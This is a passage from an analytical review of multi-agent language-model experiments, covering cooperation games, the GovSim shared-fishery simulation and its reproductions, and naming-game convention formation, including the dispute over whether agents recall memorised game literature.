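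| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market, and by about half as much (29 percentage points) in the neutral runs, which had no selection. Selection may therefore not explain the whole rise in that market. After correcting for the number of tests, Pilgrim and colleagues found neither change in the neutral condition statistically significant. They rightly add that they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting, since a moderate bias could easily go undetected in ten runs.

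They can compare each market with the neutral condition, and on that basis they attribute three of the four changes to selection: the rise in accuracy in the first market, and the falls in accuracy and token use in the second. The rise in token use in the first market was too close to the neutral result to be attributed to selection. The case for selection is strongest in the second market, where both measures moved in the opposite direction to the neutral runs.

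These results don't settle what happened in the donor game, which had a different task and an older model, but the same control would work there. The experimenter would choose the six survivors at random and shuffle the scores that newcomers see. Shuffling matters because donor-game agents know the goal, so a newcomer might become more generous after inferring from the scores that generous agents do better. If donations still rose as fast, selection would have contributed little to the increase.

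### Newer models in other games

The closest later studies changed both the game and the models, so none of them repeats the donor game. They show that the 2024 ranking is a poor guide to newer models from the same companies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how often 25 models cooperated in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. The four larger Claude models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time.

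Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, also used the Prisoner's Dilemma but found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models. He asked each model for 25 cooperative, 25 aggressive and 25 neutral strategies, then simulated populations of twelve in which successful types displaced the others. When the types started in equal numbers, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies took over in 53% of simulations, compared with 49% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models first critiqued and revised their strategies, the figures were 70% and 39%. But when the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, the figures for all four models were between 43% and 48%, with Claude slightly ahead.

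Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 simulations per condition, but all 500 draw on one set of strategies that the model wrote once, so they can't be used to measure how much the result would change with a new set. The Smallville evaluation has a similar limit, because its 100 raters all judged a single run. In the donor game, by contrast, the model writes new strategies in every run.

The most similar later study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), covers three other social dilemmas with 100 independent runs. Its agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and copied the strategies of successful peers. In all three games, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor. In two of the games, cooperation partly recovered in groups of four. So copying successful agents does not generally produce the growth that Vallinder and Hughes saw in three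 Claude runs.

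## The shared fishery and its two reproductions

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of groups that live off a shared resource, and two teams have since published reproductions of it. Together with later experiments, the reproductions confirm most of what the paper reported about individual models. But the claim that only the largest models can sustain a resource no longer holds, and the prompt used to encourage cooperation probably works for a different reason than the one the paper gave.

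### One month at the lake

Five agents, all running on the same model, play fishermen named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. Their lake starts at its capacity of 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the program carries out all five choices at once. A mayor then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run counts as a success if the fishery lasts twelve months.

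If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and the next month starts with the same stock. After a year each agent has caught 120 tons, the highest average possible.

If each agent catches 12 tons, 40 tons remain, which double to only 80. If the agents catch 12 each again, 20 tons remain and double to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. Each ends up with 32 tons. If they all catch 20 in the first month, the fishery is gone and each has 20.

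In general, if the lake holds $h$ tons, the most the group can take without shrinking next month's stock is

$$f(h) = \frac{h}{2}$$

or $h/10$ for each of the five agents. The safe share is therefore 10 tons in a full lake but only 8 in a lake of 80, which becomes important when something goes wrong.

Each agent receives a prompt to optimise its income over many months, with no instruction to be greedy or restrained. The prompt does include a worked example in which five fishermen catch a total of 30 tons from a lake holding 90 tons, and the stock recovers to 100 tons.

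### One game, three stories

Piatti and colleagues also presented the game as two other stories with identical mathematics. In the pasture story, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and in the pollution story, factory owners share a river. The team ran each model five times per story. They reported that only the most powerful models ever succeeded, and that the best, GPT-4o, lasted the full year in 53% of runs.

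That figure pools the three stories. Separating them gives a different picture:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All the other models failed every time. GPT-4-turbo's pooled success rate of 40% doesn't match its rate in any of the three scenarios, since it always saved the fish and never saved the grass. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents only have to track one quantity, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. But Claude 3 Opus did slightly better in the pasture than in the fishery, so this can't be the whole explanation.

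It's also unclear how much of the result is due to the group rather than its individual members. With eight of the 16 models, the agents emptied the lake in the first month of every fishery run, before their first conversation, so they had no chance to negotiate. Piatti and colleagues also asked each model, on its own, to choose a sustainable catch. The best model did so only about 30% of the time, but scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. Much of the difference between successful and unsuccessful groups therefore seems to come from the competence of their members.

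When the researchers removed discussion for the four models that had succeeded most often, agents overused the resource by 22% more.

The five repeats are weaker evidence than they seem because Piatti and colleagues set the temperature to zero. They acknowledge that some randomness remains, but some models showed hardly any. Llama-3-8B's five fishery runs had exactly the same score for how equally the agents shared the catch, which suggests that the runs were identical. Repeats like these show what happens when a model makes its most likely choices, but give little idea of how often the group would fail at an ordinary temperature.

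### The first reproduction

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam re-ran the fishery in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They first found that the setup files in the public code didn't work, and the original team fixed them. They then tested eight of the original models, running each setup three times, using about 70 hours of computing time.

As in the original, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o succeeded in all three runs and the other six models failed in all three. However, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. Among models not previously tested in the game, DeepSeek-V3 also succeeded every time and caught nearly the maximum, while GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models emptied the lake within a month or two.

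The agreement is less impressive than it looks because all eight re-tested models had either succeeded in all five fishery runs or failed in all five. The team left out the models with mixed results: Claude 3 Opus, with three successes, was too expensive, and Qwen-110B, with two, was too large. The reproduction therefore confirms the consistent results but leaves open whether the mixed ones would recur.

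The more detailed figures also match less well. Five agents who empty a lake of 100 tons in one month can't average more than 20 tons each, but Curvo and colleagues report averages of around 30 for some of these groups. The two teams may have calculated the figure differently. The discrepancy doesn't affect which models passed, but it means the average catches of failed groups can't be reliably compared across the two papers.

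The Amsterdam team also translated the prompts into Japanese, expecting that a language associated with collectivist values might encourage cooperation. The translation made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months and GPT-4o-mini still lasted one, while GPT-4o lasted eleven.

### Rubbish instead of fish

Curvo and colleagues then inverted the game. The agents share a house where rubbish accumulates, and each decides how much to take out at a loss to itself. If the rubbish reaches 100 units, the house becomes unlivable. They describe this version as mathematically equivalent to the fishery.

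Eight models that had failed the fishery tried the new task. Five of them, including GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models, now succeeded in every run. Llama-2-7B succeeded in one run of three, and only Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen model never did. (The text counts Llama-2-7B among the models that passed, but the table gives it a success rate of 0.3.)

The researchers attribute the change to loss aversion, the tendency to take more trouble to avoid a loss than to obtain a gain. A simpler possibility is that some models tend to name large numbers, which is selfish in the fishery but generous in the house. An agent that always answers "20" would help empty the lake in the first month and keep the house very clean, even if it understood neither situation. An experimenter could test this by asking the fishermen how many tons to leave in the lake instead of how many to catch. If the models that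 failed before now succeed, they were probably just naming large numbers.

Agents in the rubbish task also talked about taking turns, which agents in the fishery did not. In one DeepSeek-V3 run, they agreed that everyone would remove 12 units a month and that a rotating volunteer would remove 5 more. Models apparently propose rotas like the gardeners' in the earlier example for household chores but not for fishing. Curvo and colleagues note that the agents only sometimes followed through.

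### When one agent overfishes

In all the runs so far, the five agents shared a model. Curvo and colleagues also mixed models that had passed the fishery with GPT-4o-mini, which had failed it:

| Group | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
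| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 |

According to the text, the new experiments had five runs each, but a table note gives three. Three must be right for these groups, since a success rate of 0.3 can't come from five runs, and the text lists three run lengths for the second group: 3, 4 and 12 months. That group's average of 6.3 months is misleading because no run ended near it.

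The most interesting comparison is between the first and last rows. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo each managed the lake almost perfectly on their own. With a single GPT-4o-mini agent added, one group survived every time and the other never did. A split this complete, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in ten, so the result needs more runs, but the arithmetic of the lake suggests an explanation.

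In a conversation that Curvo and colleagues print, four DeepSeek-V3 agents have caught 10 tons each and the GPT-4o-mini agent, Luke, has caught 20. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The others question Luke politely, he agrees that the group should set a limit, and everyone settles on 10 tons each. This sounds like a triumph of negotiation. But 10 tons is the safe share in a full lake, and this lake is no longer full. If the agents keep strictly to their agreement, the stock at the start of each month goes

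$$100 \to 80 \to 60 \to 20 \to 0$$

and they empty the lake in month four. The GPT-4-turbo groups lasted 3.7 months on average, about what this mistake would produce. When GPT-4-turbo agents had the lake to themselves, they caught exactly 10 tons every month, so they never had to work out what to do after a bad one.

The DeepSeek-V3 agents must have adjusted. In the month after the printed conversation, one of them caught only 6 tons. The group still took 46 tons, above the safe total of 40, but Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents fished below their share when necessary to prevent a collapse. With two overfishing agents, the first month did more damage, and only one run in three recovered.

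A perfect record in a group of identical agents is therefore weak evidence of how the group will cope with one careless member. Piatti and colleagues had tested something similar by adding a greedy newcomer after three months. The fishery group survived all five runs, although its average catch fell from 108.8 tons to 81.0. Across the three stories, the number of successful runs fell from 8 of 15 to 5, so every pasture and pollution run with a newcomer must have failed. But the established agents in that test had been instructed in their persona to care about their village, which probably helped. It's also uncertain which model the agents ran on, since the text names GPT-4o but 108.8 tons is GPT-4-turbo's score.

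### What the universalization prompt adds

In moral philosophy, universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues thought that agents overfished because they failed to consider what would happen if everyone did, so they added a line to each agent's memory: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The program replaces F with the current limit, which is 10 when the lake is full.

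The line increased survival time by four months on average across models and stories. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku went from failing every run to succeeding in every run. The effect depended on the story. Llama-3-70B also succeeded every time in the pollution story but still ruined the pasture in the first month.

Curvo and colleagues reproduced the benefit of the added line in the fishery. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models had no successful runs without the line and succeeded in all three runs with it. With the two Llama-2 models, the fishery still collapsed immediately. Qwen2.5-7B's survival time rose from one month to an average of 7.7, with one successful run, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B barely improved. The paper's text swaps the two Qwen results. The direction of the effect was more reproducible than its size, since Llama-3-8B had succeeded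 in only one of five runs with the same line in the original study.

In the second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the line helps, but concluded that the benefit comes mainly from the number in it, not the principle. They also tried prompts based on other kinds of social reasoning, and those with explicit numbers consistently did better than those with abstract ethical advice.

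This makes sense because the line gives agents the safe catch, which they would otherwise have to calculate. The question "What if everybody did that?" doesn't supply that number by itself. All five agents see the same number, so they have an obvious limit to agree on before they talk. The program also recalculates it every month, which would have prevented the mistake that may have caused the GPT-4-turbo groups to fail.

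GPT-4o's catches fit the same explanation. Without the added line, its agents averaged 5.9 tons a month in both the original runs and the reproduction, close to the 6 tons each in the standard prompt's worked example, where five fishermen catch 30 tons. With the line, which contains the number 10, the averages rose to 9.8 and 9.7. GPT-4o already survived every time without the line, so the line couldn't improve its survival, but its agents seem to catch roughly whatever amount is in the prompt. This can't be the full explanation, because the pasture prompt contains the same worked example and GPT-4o usually failed there.

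The line is still useful for getting a group of agents to conserve a resource, since two teams have now confirmed that it works. But its success is poor evidence that moral reasoning makes agents cooperate, and the line only works if the programmer already knows the safe limit, which people in real fisheries often dispute.

### Smaller and newer models

Piatti and colleagues' claim that only the largest models succeed fairly described the models they tested. DeepSeek-V3's success was consistent with it, since that model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. But Silverio and colleagues found a counterexample in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which could sustain the resource with 14 billion parameters. Qwen-110B, about eight times larger, had done so in only 3 of 15 runs in 2024. The newer model's training evidently made up for its smaller size.

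*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports the closest test of more recent models. Its standard fishery keeps the five agents, the 100 tons, the doubling and the twelve rounds, but each agent also needs 7 tons a round to survive. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and leaves the game for good if they run short. A full lake can supply 50 tons a round and the agents need only 35, so nobody has to starve. In a second version, the agents can also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Rehm ran each version five times with each model.

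| Model | Reached round 12 | Reached it with nobody starving | The same, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Without laws, 29 of the 40 runs reached the end, so success is no longer unusual. Most of the models are small or mid-sized, and their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

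Newer models don't always succeed, however. The Claude Haiku 4.5 groups took more than the safe total in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. The Mistral Large 3 results show why the lake's survival is an incomplete measure of success. Those groups never overfished, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents remained at the end, even though the lake could have fed all five.

GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record also deserves some suspicion. In all five runs, its agents shared the fish exactly equally and took exactly 70% of the possible yield, as they would if each caught 7 tons every round, the amount an agent needs under the rules. This requirement should make the game harder, but it also gives the agents a number that happens to be safe, much as the universalization line did.

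Groups also fail differently now. Rehm found that a single agent almost never takes more than the whole group's safe total any more; this happened in at most about 1% of catches. Lakes now usually collapse because several agents each take somewhat too much.

Nobody starved in 30 of 40 runs with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without them. This is weak evidence that laws help, because after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Among individual models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most promising result, going from no successes to four.

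### Different instructions and elected leaders

Two other studies from 2026 changed the scaffold more drastically. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without discussion. They told agents either to predict what the others would do and respond to that, or to work out from the situation and their own role how the group should divide the resource. Agents had the same information in both cases, but total gain was 207 with the first instruction and 400 with the second. A GovSim score therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and researchers should be careful about treating it as a measure of how cooperative the model is.

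*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to the fishery. Groups of eight agents play for six cycles. The stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of reliably doubling, so different seeds produce different histories even at temperature zero. Candidates propose a policy, the other agents vote, and the winner's policy guides everyone's next catch but is not binding. Each setup had ten runs, on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were no longer new by 2026.

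In Faulkner and colleagues' version of the game, none of the ten GPT-4o groups without a leader lasted six cycles. GPT-4o had kept the five-agent fishery going in all eight runs across the original study and its reproduction. Faulkner and colleagues changed the number of agents, the regrowth and other parts of the game at the same time, so it's unclear which change was responsible. But the failures show that even GovSim's most consistent success doesn't extend far beyond the original settings.

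With elected leaders, 63% of the GPT-4o runs survived. In groups of twenty agents on GPT-4.1, the survival rate rose from 0% to 90%. Across all the models, survival time was 129% longer with elected leaders than with none.

It's less clear that the elections themselves caused the improvement. When the researchers appointed a leader whose persona valued the group's welfare, 90% of the eight-agent GPT-4o runs lasted, a higher share than under elected leaders. Elected leaders did better than appointed ones only on average, because the appointed ones included a competitive leader under whom every run failed. Elections seem to help mainly by keeping a group from getting stuck with such a leader.

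The groups with elections also had different members. Four of their eight agents were candidates with assigned values, while the leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral fishermen. GPT-4o groups survived in nine of ten runs when three of the four candidates were altruistic or cared about the group, and in five of ten with either of the other two mixes of candidates. An experimenter could isolate the effect of voting by keeping the same candidates and choosing the winner by lot.

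## Naming conventions and the dispute over memorised games

Unlike the agents in the fishery, agents in the naming game cannot discuss what to do. They can only pick a name and see whether a partner picked the same one. Yet when partners meet at random, the whole group nearly always ends up using a single name. Few findings about agent societies have been reproduced so reliably. Researchers still dispute whether the agents work out the convention between them or repeat what their models learned from published papers about such games.

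### Three encounters by hand

Researchers use the naming game to study conventions such as greetings, where it matters more that people all do the same thing than which thing they do. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses a version played by language-model agents. In each round, the program picks two agents at random, and each privately chooses a name from a list of letters. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. The program records the choices and points in both agents' memories, which hold their last five encounters.

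No agent sees what the rest of the group is doing. The prompt describes a game between two players, with no mention of a group, and has the model decide, as an outside observer, what Player 1 should pick. The program also shuffles the list of names before every choice, so agents can't coordinate by all picking the first one.

The paper reports how often Llama 3.1 70B picks each name after a given history, so readers can trace a small invented group by hand. For example, Ana, Ben and Chen might start with empty memories and a list containing only the names Q and M.

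1. Ana meets Ben. With an empty memory, the model picks M 51% of the time and Q 49%. Ana happens to pick Q and Ben picks M, so both lose 50 points.
2. Ana meets Chen. After playing Q and seeing M, the model switches to M 95% of the time, so Ana picks M. Chen, with nothing to go on, happens to pick M too. Both gain 100 points.
3. Ben meets Chen. Ben played M and saw Q, so he is almost certain to pick Q. Chen's M has just worked, so he picks it again. They don't match, and both lose 50 points.

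Ana will now almost certainly pick M next time, Ben has an 85% chance of picking M, and Chen has an 84% chance of picking Q. The group hasn't agreed on a name yet, but its members follow a simple rule of keeping a name that has just worked and taking the partner's name after a failure. In the printed data, agents kept a successful name 99.4% of the time and dropped a failed one 97.3% of the time. Once one name is slightly more common, agents match on it and keep it more often, until no other name is left.

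Ben's position also shows how a group can come to favour one name. He has failed twice, first with M against Q and then with Q against M. If the model treated the two letters alike, an agent with the same history but the letters swapped would pick Q as often as Ben picks M, which is 85% of the time. That agent picks Q only 45% of the time.

### What happened with four models

Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 agents that chose names from a list of ten letters. They used Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. Groups on every model settled on a single name, at similar speeds except for Llama 2, which took longer. With Llama 3, groups still converged when the researchers tried up to 200 agents and a list of all 26 letters.

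Ashery and colleagues also found that the winning name was not random. With the full alphabet, groups always settled on A, as expected, because single agents already preferred it. When the list contained only Q and M, agents with empty memories picked each letter about half the time, but groups of these agents still favoured M. The researchers call this collective bias.

They also tested how firmly a group keeps to its convention. They filled every agent's memory with one name and then introduced committed agents, which always pick the other name. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted the whole group, taken from the supplement to the preprint, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024).

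| Model | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Convergence held across all four models, but the other two findings varied widely. The share of committed agents needed to tip a group ranged from none to 67%, which is a majority. Human groups in a comparable experiment tipped at about 25%. Some of the variation between models may come from the set-up, since the Llama 3 groups were twice as large, remembered three encounters instead of five and had only three runs per test.

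Ashery and colleagues report collective bias in all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Its runs split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. Claude groups also needed the same number of committed agents to overturn either name, as one would expect if neither name were stronger. The bias also depends on the letters. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, 24 of 40 runs ended on F, a split that chance could easily produce.

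Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, have since independently rebuilt the experiment from its published description with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran eight variants 20 times each, and groups converged in all eight, as in the original. In each of the seven variants that kept the outside-observer wording, between 30% and 55% of runs ended on M, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Across those seven, 56 of 140 runs ended on M. A fair coin would land that far from half only about one time in 45, so there may be a mild bias towards Q, the name that lost in the original. The bias changed with the wording. When the prompt addressed the model as a player instead of an observer, all 20 runs ended on M, about three times faster.

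The phrase "without individual bias" means only that an agent's first choice is unbiased. As Ben's mirror image shows, the same model can still treat Q and M differently once it has a history, and that is a property of the single model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a team that includes all three original researchers recorded a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, then simulated groups from this table without calling the model again. The simulations closely matched live runs. The table therefore contains everything the model contributes, and the interactions determine what outcome a group reaches from it, including how that outcome depends on the group's size.

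### The objection that the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the naming conventions emerge spontaneously. Data leakage means that a model was tested on material it had already seen in training. The literature on coordination games is large and old, and the prompt plainly describes such a game, so a model that recognises it may simply reproduce the known outcome.

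To check whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what existing theory the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer can't distinguish agents that organise themselves from agents that reproduce what was in their training data.

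The critics don't think disguising the game would do much to rule out memorisation. Ashery and colleagues had already tried random strings as names and two rewordings of the prompt, and groups still reached a biased consensus. But random names leave the structure of the game intact, and a model could recognise it from the payoffs alone.

Barrie and Törnberg also object to a line of the simulation code that, by their account, makes agents discard all other names after a match. Discarding them makes further matches on the remaining name more likely, whatever the model does.

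### The authors' reply

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer the complaint about the code by saying that the rule, under which a match erases everything else from an agent's memory, is a standard part of the naming game. The rule also treats all names alike, so it can't explain why M beats Q. This is a fair answer for the bias towards M but not for convergence. A better defence is that the published memory records include an agent that still remembers its failed Q after matching on M, which shouldn't be possible if the match erased everything else.

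On leakage, they first asked eight models, five times each, whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population. Every answer was one opponent, so the models don't seem to connect the prompt with the literature on how populations form conventions. The models' advice for two players would also work badly in a group. If every pair kept its first successful name for good, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree.

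Next, they argue that committed minorities should fail to change the convention if agents are following a script. Once everyone uses M, the textbook move is to keep using M, yet the agents switch to Q when enough partners insist on it. They add that recognising a game when asked about it doesn't prove that a model relies on that knowledge while playing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, models often don't play as someone who knew the literature would.

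The result they consider hardest to explain by leakage is the zero in the table. When Llama 3.1 groups started with every memory full of successful matches on Q, they abandoned Q and moved to M without any committed agents. Nothing in the literature on coordination games recommends leaving a convention that works for everyone, and the other three models didn't do it. (In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), some DeepSeek groups switch names unprompted too.)

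The published probabilities suggest how this happens. After two successful encounters with Q, Llama 3.1 abandons it 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for M. When a partner then picks the other name, an agent switches 94% of the time if it had been using Q and 84% if it had been using M. These figures are for agents with two encounters in memory, whereas agents in the groups remembered five. Still, they show how small differences in the way one model treats the two names could add up to a change of convention that no agent intended.

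### Recalling the ending or recalling the rule

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of leakage. A model might recall the game's outcome, in which everyone converges on a name and keeps using it, or only a rule of play, such as keeping a name that works.

The reply is a convincing answer to the objection that the agents recalled the game's outcome. A group repeating a textbook result would not drift from Q to M, and 24 agents could not have learned from a textbook which letter to pick. But the reply does little to rule out that the agents recalled a rule for playing the game. An agent that has learned, after a mismatch, to switch to the name its partner chose will help a group converge, and it will also give way to a committed minority. Ashery and colleagues accept that their agents may have learned such a rule and say that it wouldn't be a problem.

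Whether a learned rule is a problem depends on the claim. Its origin doesn't matter if the question is what AI agents will do when they have to coordinate, because the convention still arises from interaction and no agent's instructions contain it. But it matters a lot to the claim that language models independently behave as people do, because the models could be copying human behaviour they learned about in training. Barrie and Törnberg admit that people learn from research too. Economics students, for example, are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games.

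### Why more runs can't settle it

Suppose a run ends in consensus with probability $p_R$ if the agents are recalling the game and $p_I$ if they are working it out through interaction. By Bayes' rule, the odds of recall after $n$ runs that all end in consensus are

$$\frac{P(\text{recall} \mid n \text{ runs})}{P(\text{interaction} \mid n \text{ runs})} = \frac{P(\text{recall})}{P(\text{interaction})} \times \left(\frac{p_R}{p_I}\right)^n$$

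Recall and interaction both predict consensus in nearly every run, so $p_R/p_I$ is about 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, more runs don't change the odds of recall against interaction. A reader who initially thought recall twice as likely as interaction should still think so after 40,000 runs.

Repeating the experiment with a different model does little to settle the dispute, because the models' training texts overlap. The runs by Downes and colleagues make it more certain that language-model agents converge, but they don't support one explanation over the other. Newer models may even have been trained on the 2025 paper.

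### Tests that separate recall from interaction

A test is useful only if the two explanations predict different outcomes. One way to design such a test is to change something that affects the interactions but doesn't appear in the prompt, so that the model can't recall the outcome that goes with that condition.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) were mainly interested in how to design groups. They placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight networks, where each agent could only meet the same three neighbours, and ran the game 432 times. The prompt identified it as a coordination game, so the agents were certain to recognise it, but didn't describe the network.

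The outcome still depended on the network. Where an agent's neighbours tended to be linked to each other, the group was more likely to stay split between several names. With a memory of ten encounters, these clustered groups settled into their final state after about 190 encounters, compared with 615 in more open networks. With a memory of two, the clustered groups were slower, taking 926 encounters compared with 419. Agents remembering how the game ends can't explain these differences, since they all had the same description of the game.

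The study also bears on the complaint about the code. Agents kept a plain list of recent encounters and erased nothing after a match, but the number of competing names still fell quickly. The best simple predictor of an agent's choice was its partners' recent choices. This supports the view that interaction caused the group's outcome, but it is equally compatible with the model having learned a rule of play in training.

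Researchers can also remove the game from the prompt. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), each agent's prompt contained only its own list of words and a question about whether to add another. It mentioned no partner, reward or game, which leaves little for a model to recognise. Groups on three open-weight models still tended towards one word, though with one model at its lowest temperature several words remained in use when the simulation stopped.

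Unfortunately, this experiment is open to the complaint about the code. Whenever the listening agent answered yes, the program deleted all other words from both agents' lists. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a yes to a word already on the list and $\phi$ the probability of a yes to a new one. For two competing words in a very large group, De Nobili and colleagues show that one word takes over if

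$$\pi > \frac{1+2\phi}{3}$$

If agents never say yes to new words, they can reach consensus by saying yes to familiar ones a little more than a third of the time. A program with the deletion rule can therefore produce consensus from quite erratic answers, so the result is weak evidence about the models.

Shuffling the names for each agent separates the effect of interaction from the effect of a shared preference. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, first showed every agent the same ten names in the same order, and conventions seemed to form without any negotiation. When each agent saw the names in its own order, groups on seven of eight models still converged but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and groups on the eighth no longer converged reliably. Much of the apparent coordination had come from the shared order.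 Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start, so this flaw doesn't affect their result.

A more direct test of recall is to change the payoffs. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection. In his version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of twelve models used that threshold. Another rejected low offers only in the altered version, but used the threshold people use in the ordinary game, which looks a lot like recall.

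Bin Tareaf's software includes a version of the naming game that rewards partners for picking different names. If agents still converged on one name, they would be following the game they had memorised, whereas picking different names would suggest they were at least responding to the payoffs. Of everything he tested, he rated only the formation of conventions as robust. The naming game was not among the five studies that *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-ran to check the validity of agent societies.

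None of these tests can establish where an agent's rule of play came from. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that could not have appeared in any model's training data, or looking inside the model for signs that it recognises the situation. An experimenter could also suppress the internal features that respond to text about coordination games. If groups still converged, their convergence would not have depended on that knowledge. The most direct test would be to train a model on text that excludes the literature on games and conventions, though that text would still contain many stories about people who learn to do as their neighbours do.

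## How the number of agents changes which convention wins

Naming-game groups nearly always agree on a name, but the name can vary from run to run, as it did when some Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups chose M and others Q. Flint and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) found that this variation depends heavily on the number of agents. Small groups often choose one word in some runs and a second word in others, while large groups on the same model almost always choose the same word.

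### How interaction changes a preference

The game is the same as in the previous section, with two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters. Flint and colleagues picked eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning and four older models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. For each model and word pair, they ran 1,000 simulations of 24 agents each. They then measured how often a single agent with an empty memory picks a word, and compared this with how often a whole group ends up using it.

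Interaction between agents can amplify, create or reverse a preference. Single agents on GPT-4o and Llama lean towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settle on "Mexican" more often than expected from that lean alone. Single agents pick "White" and "African" about equally often, but groups favour "African". Single agents prefer "straight" to "gay", but most groups settle on "gay".

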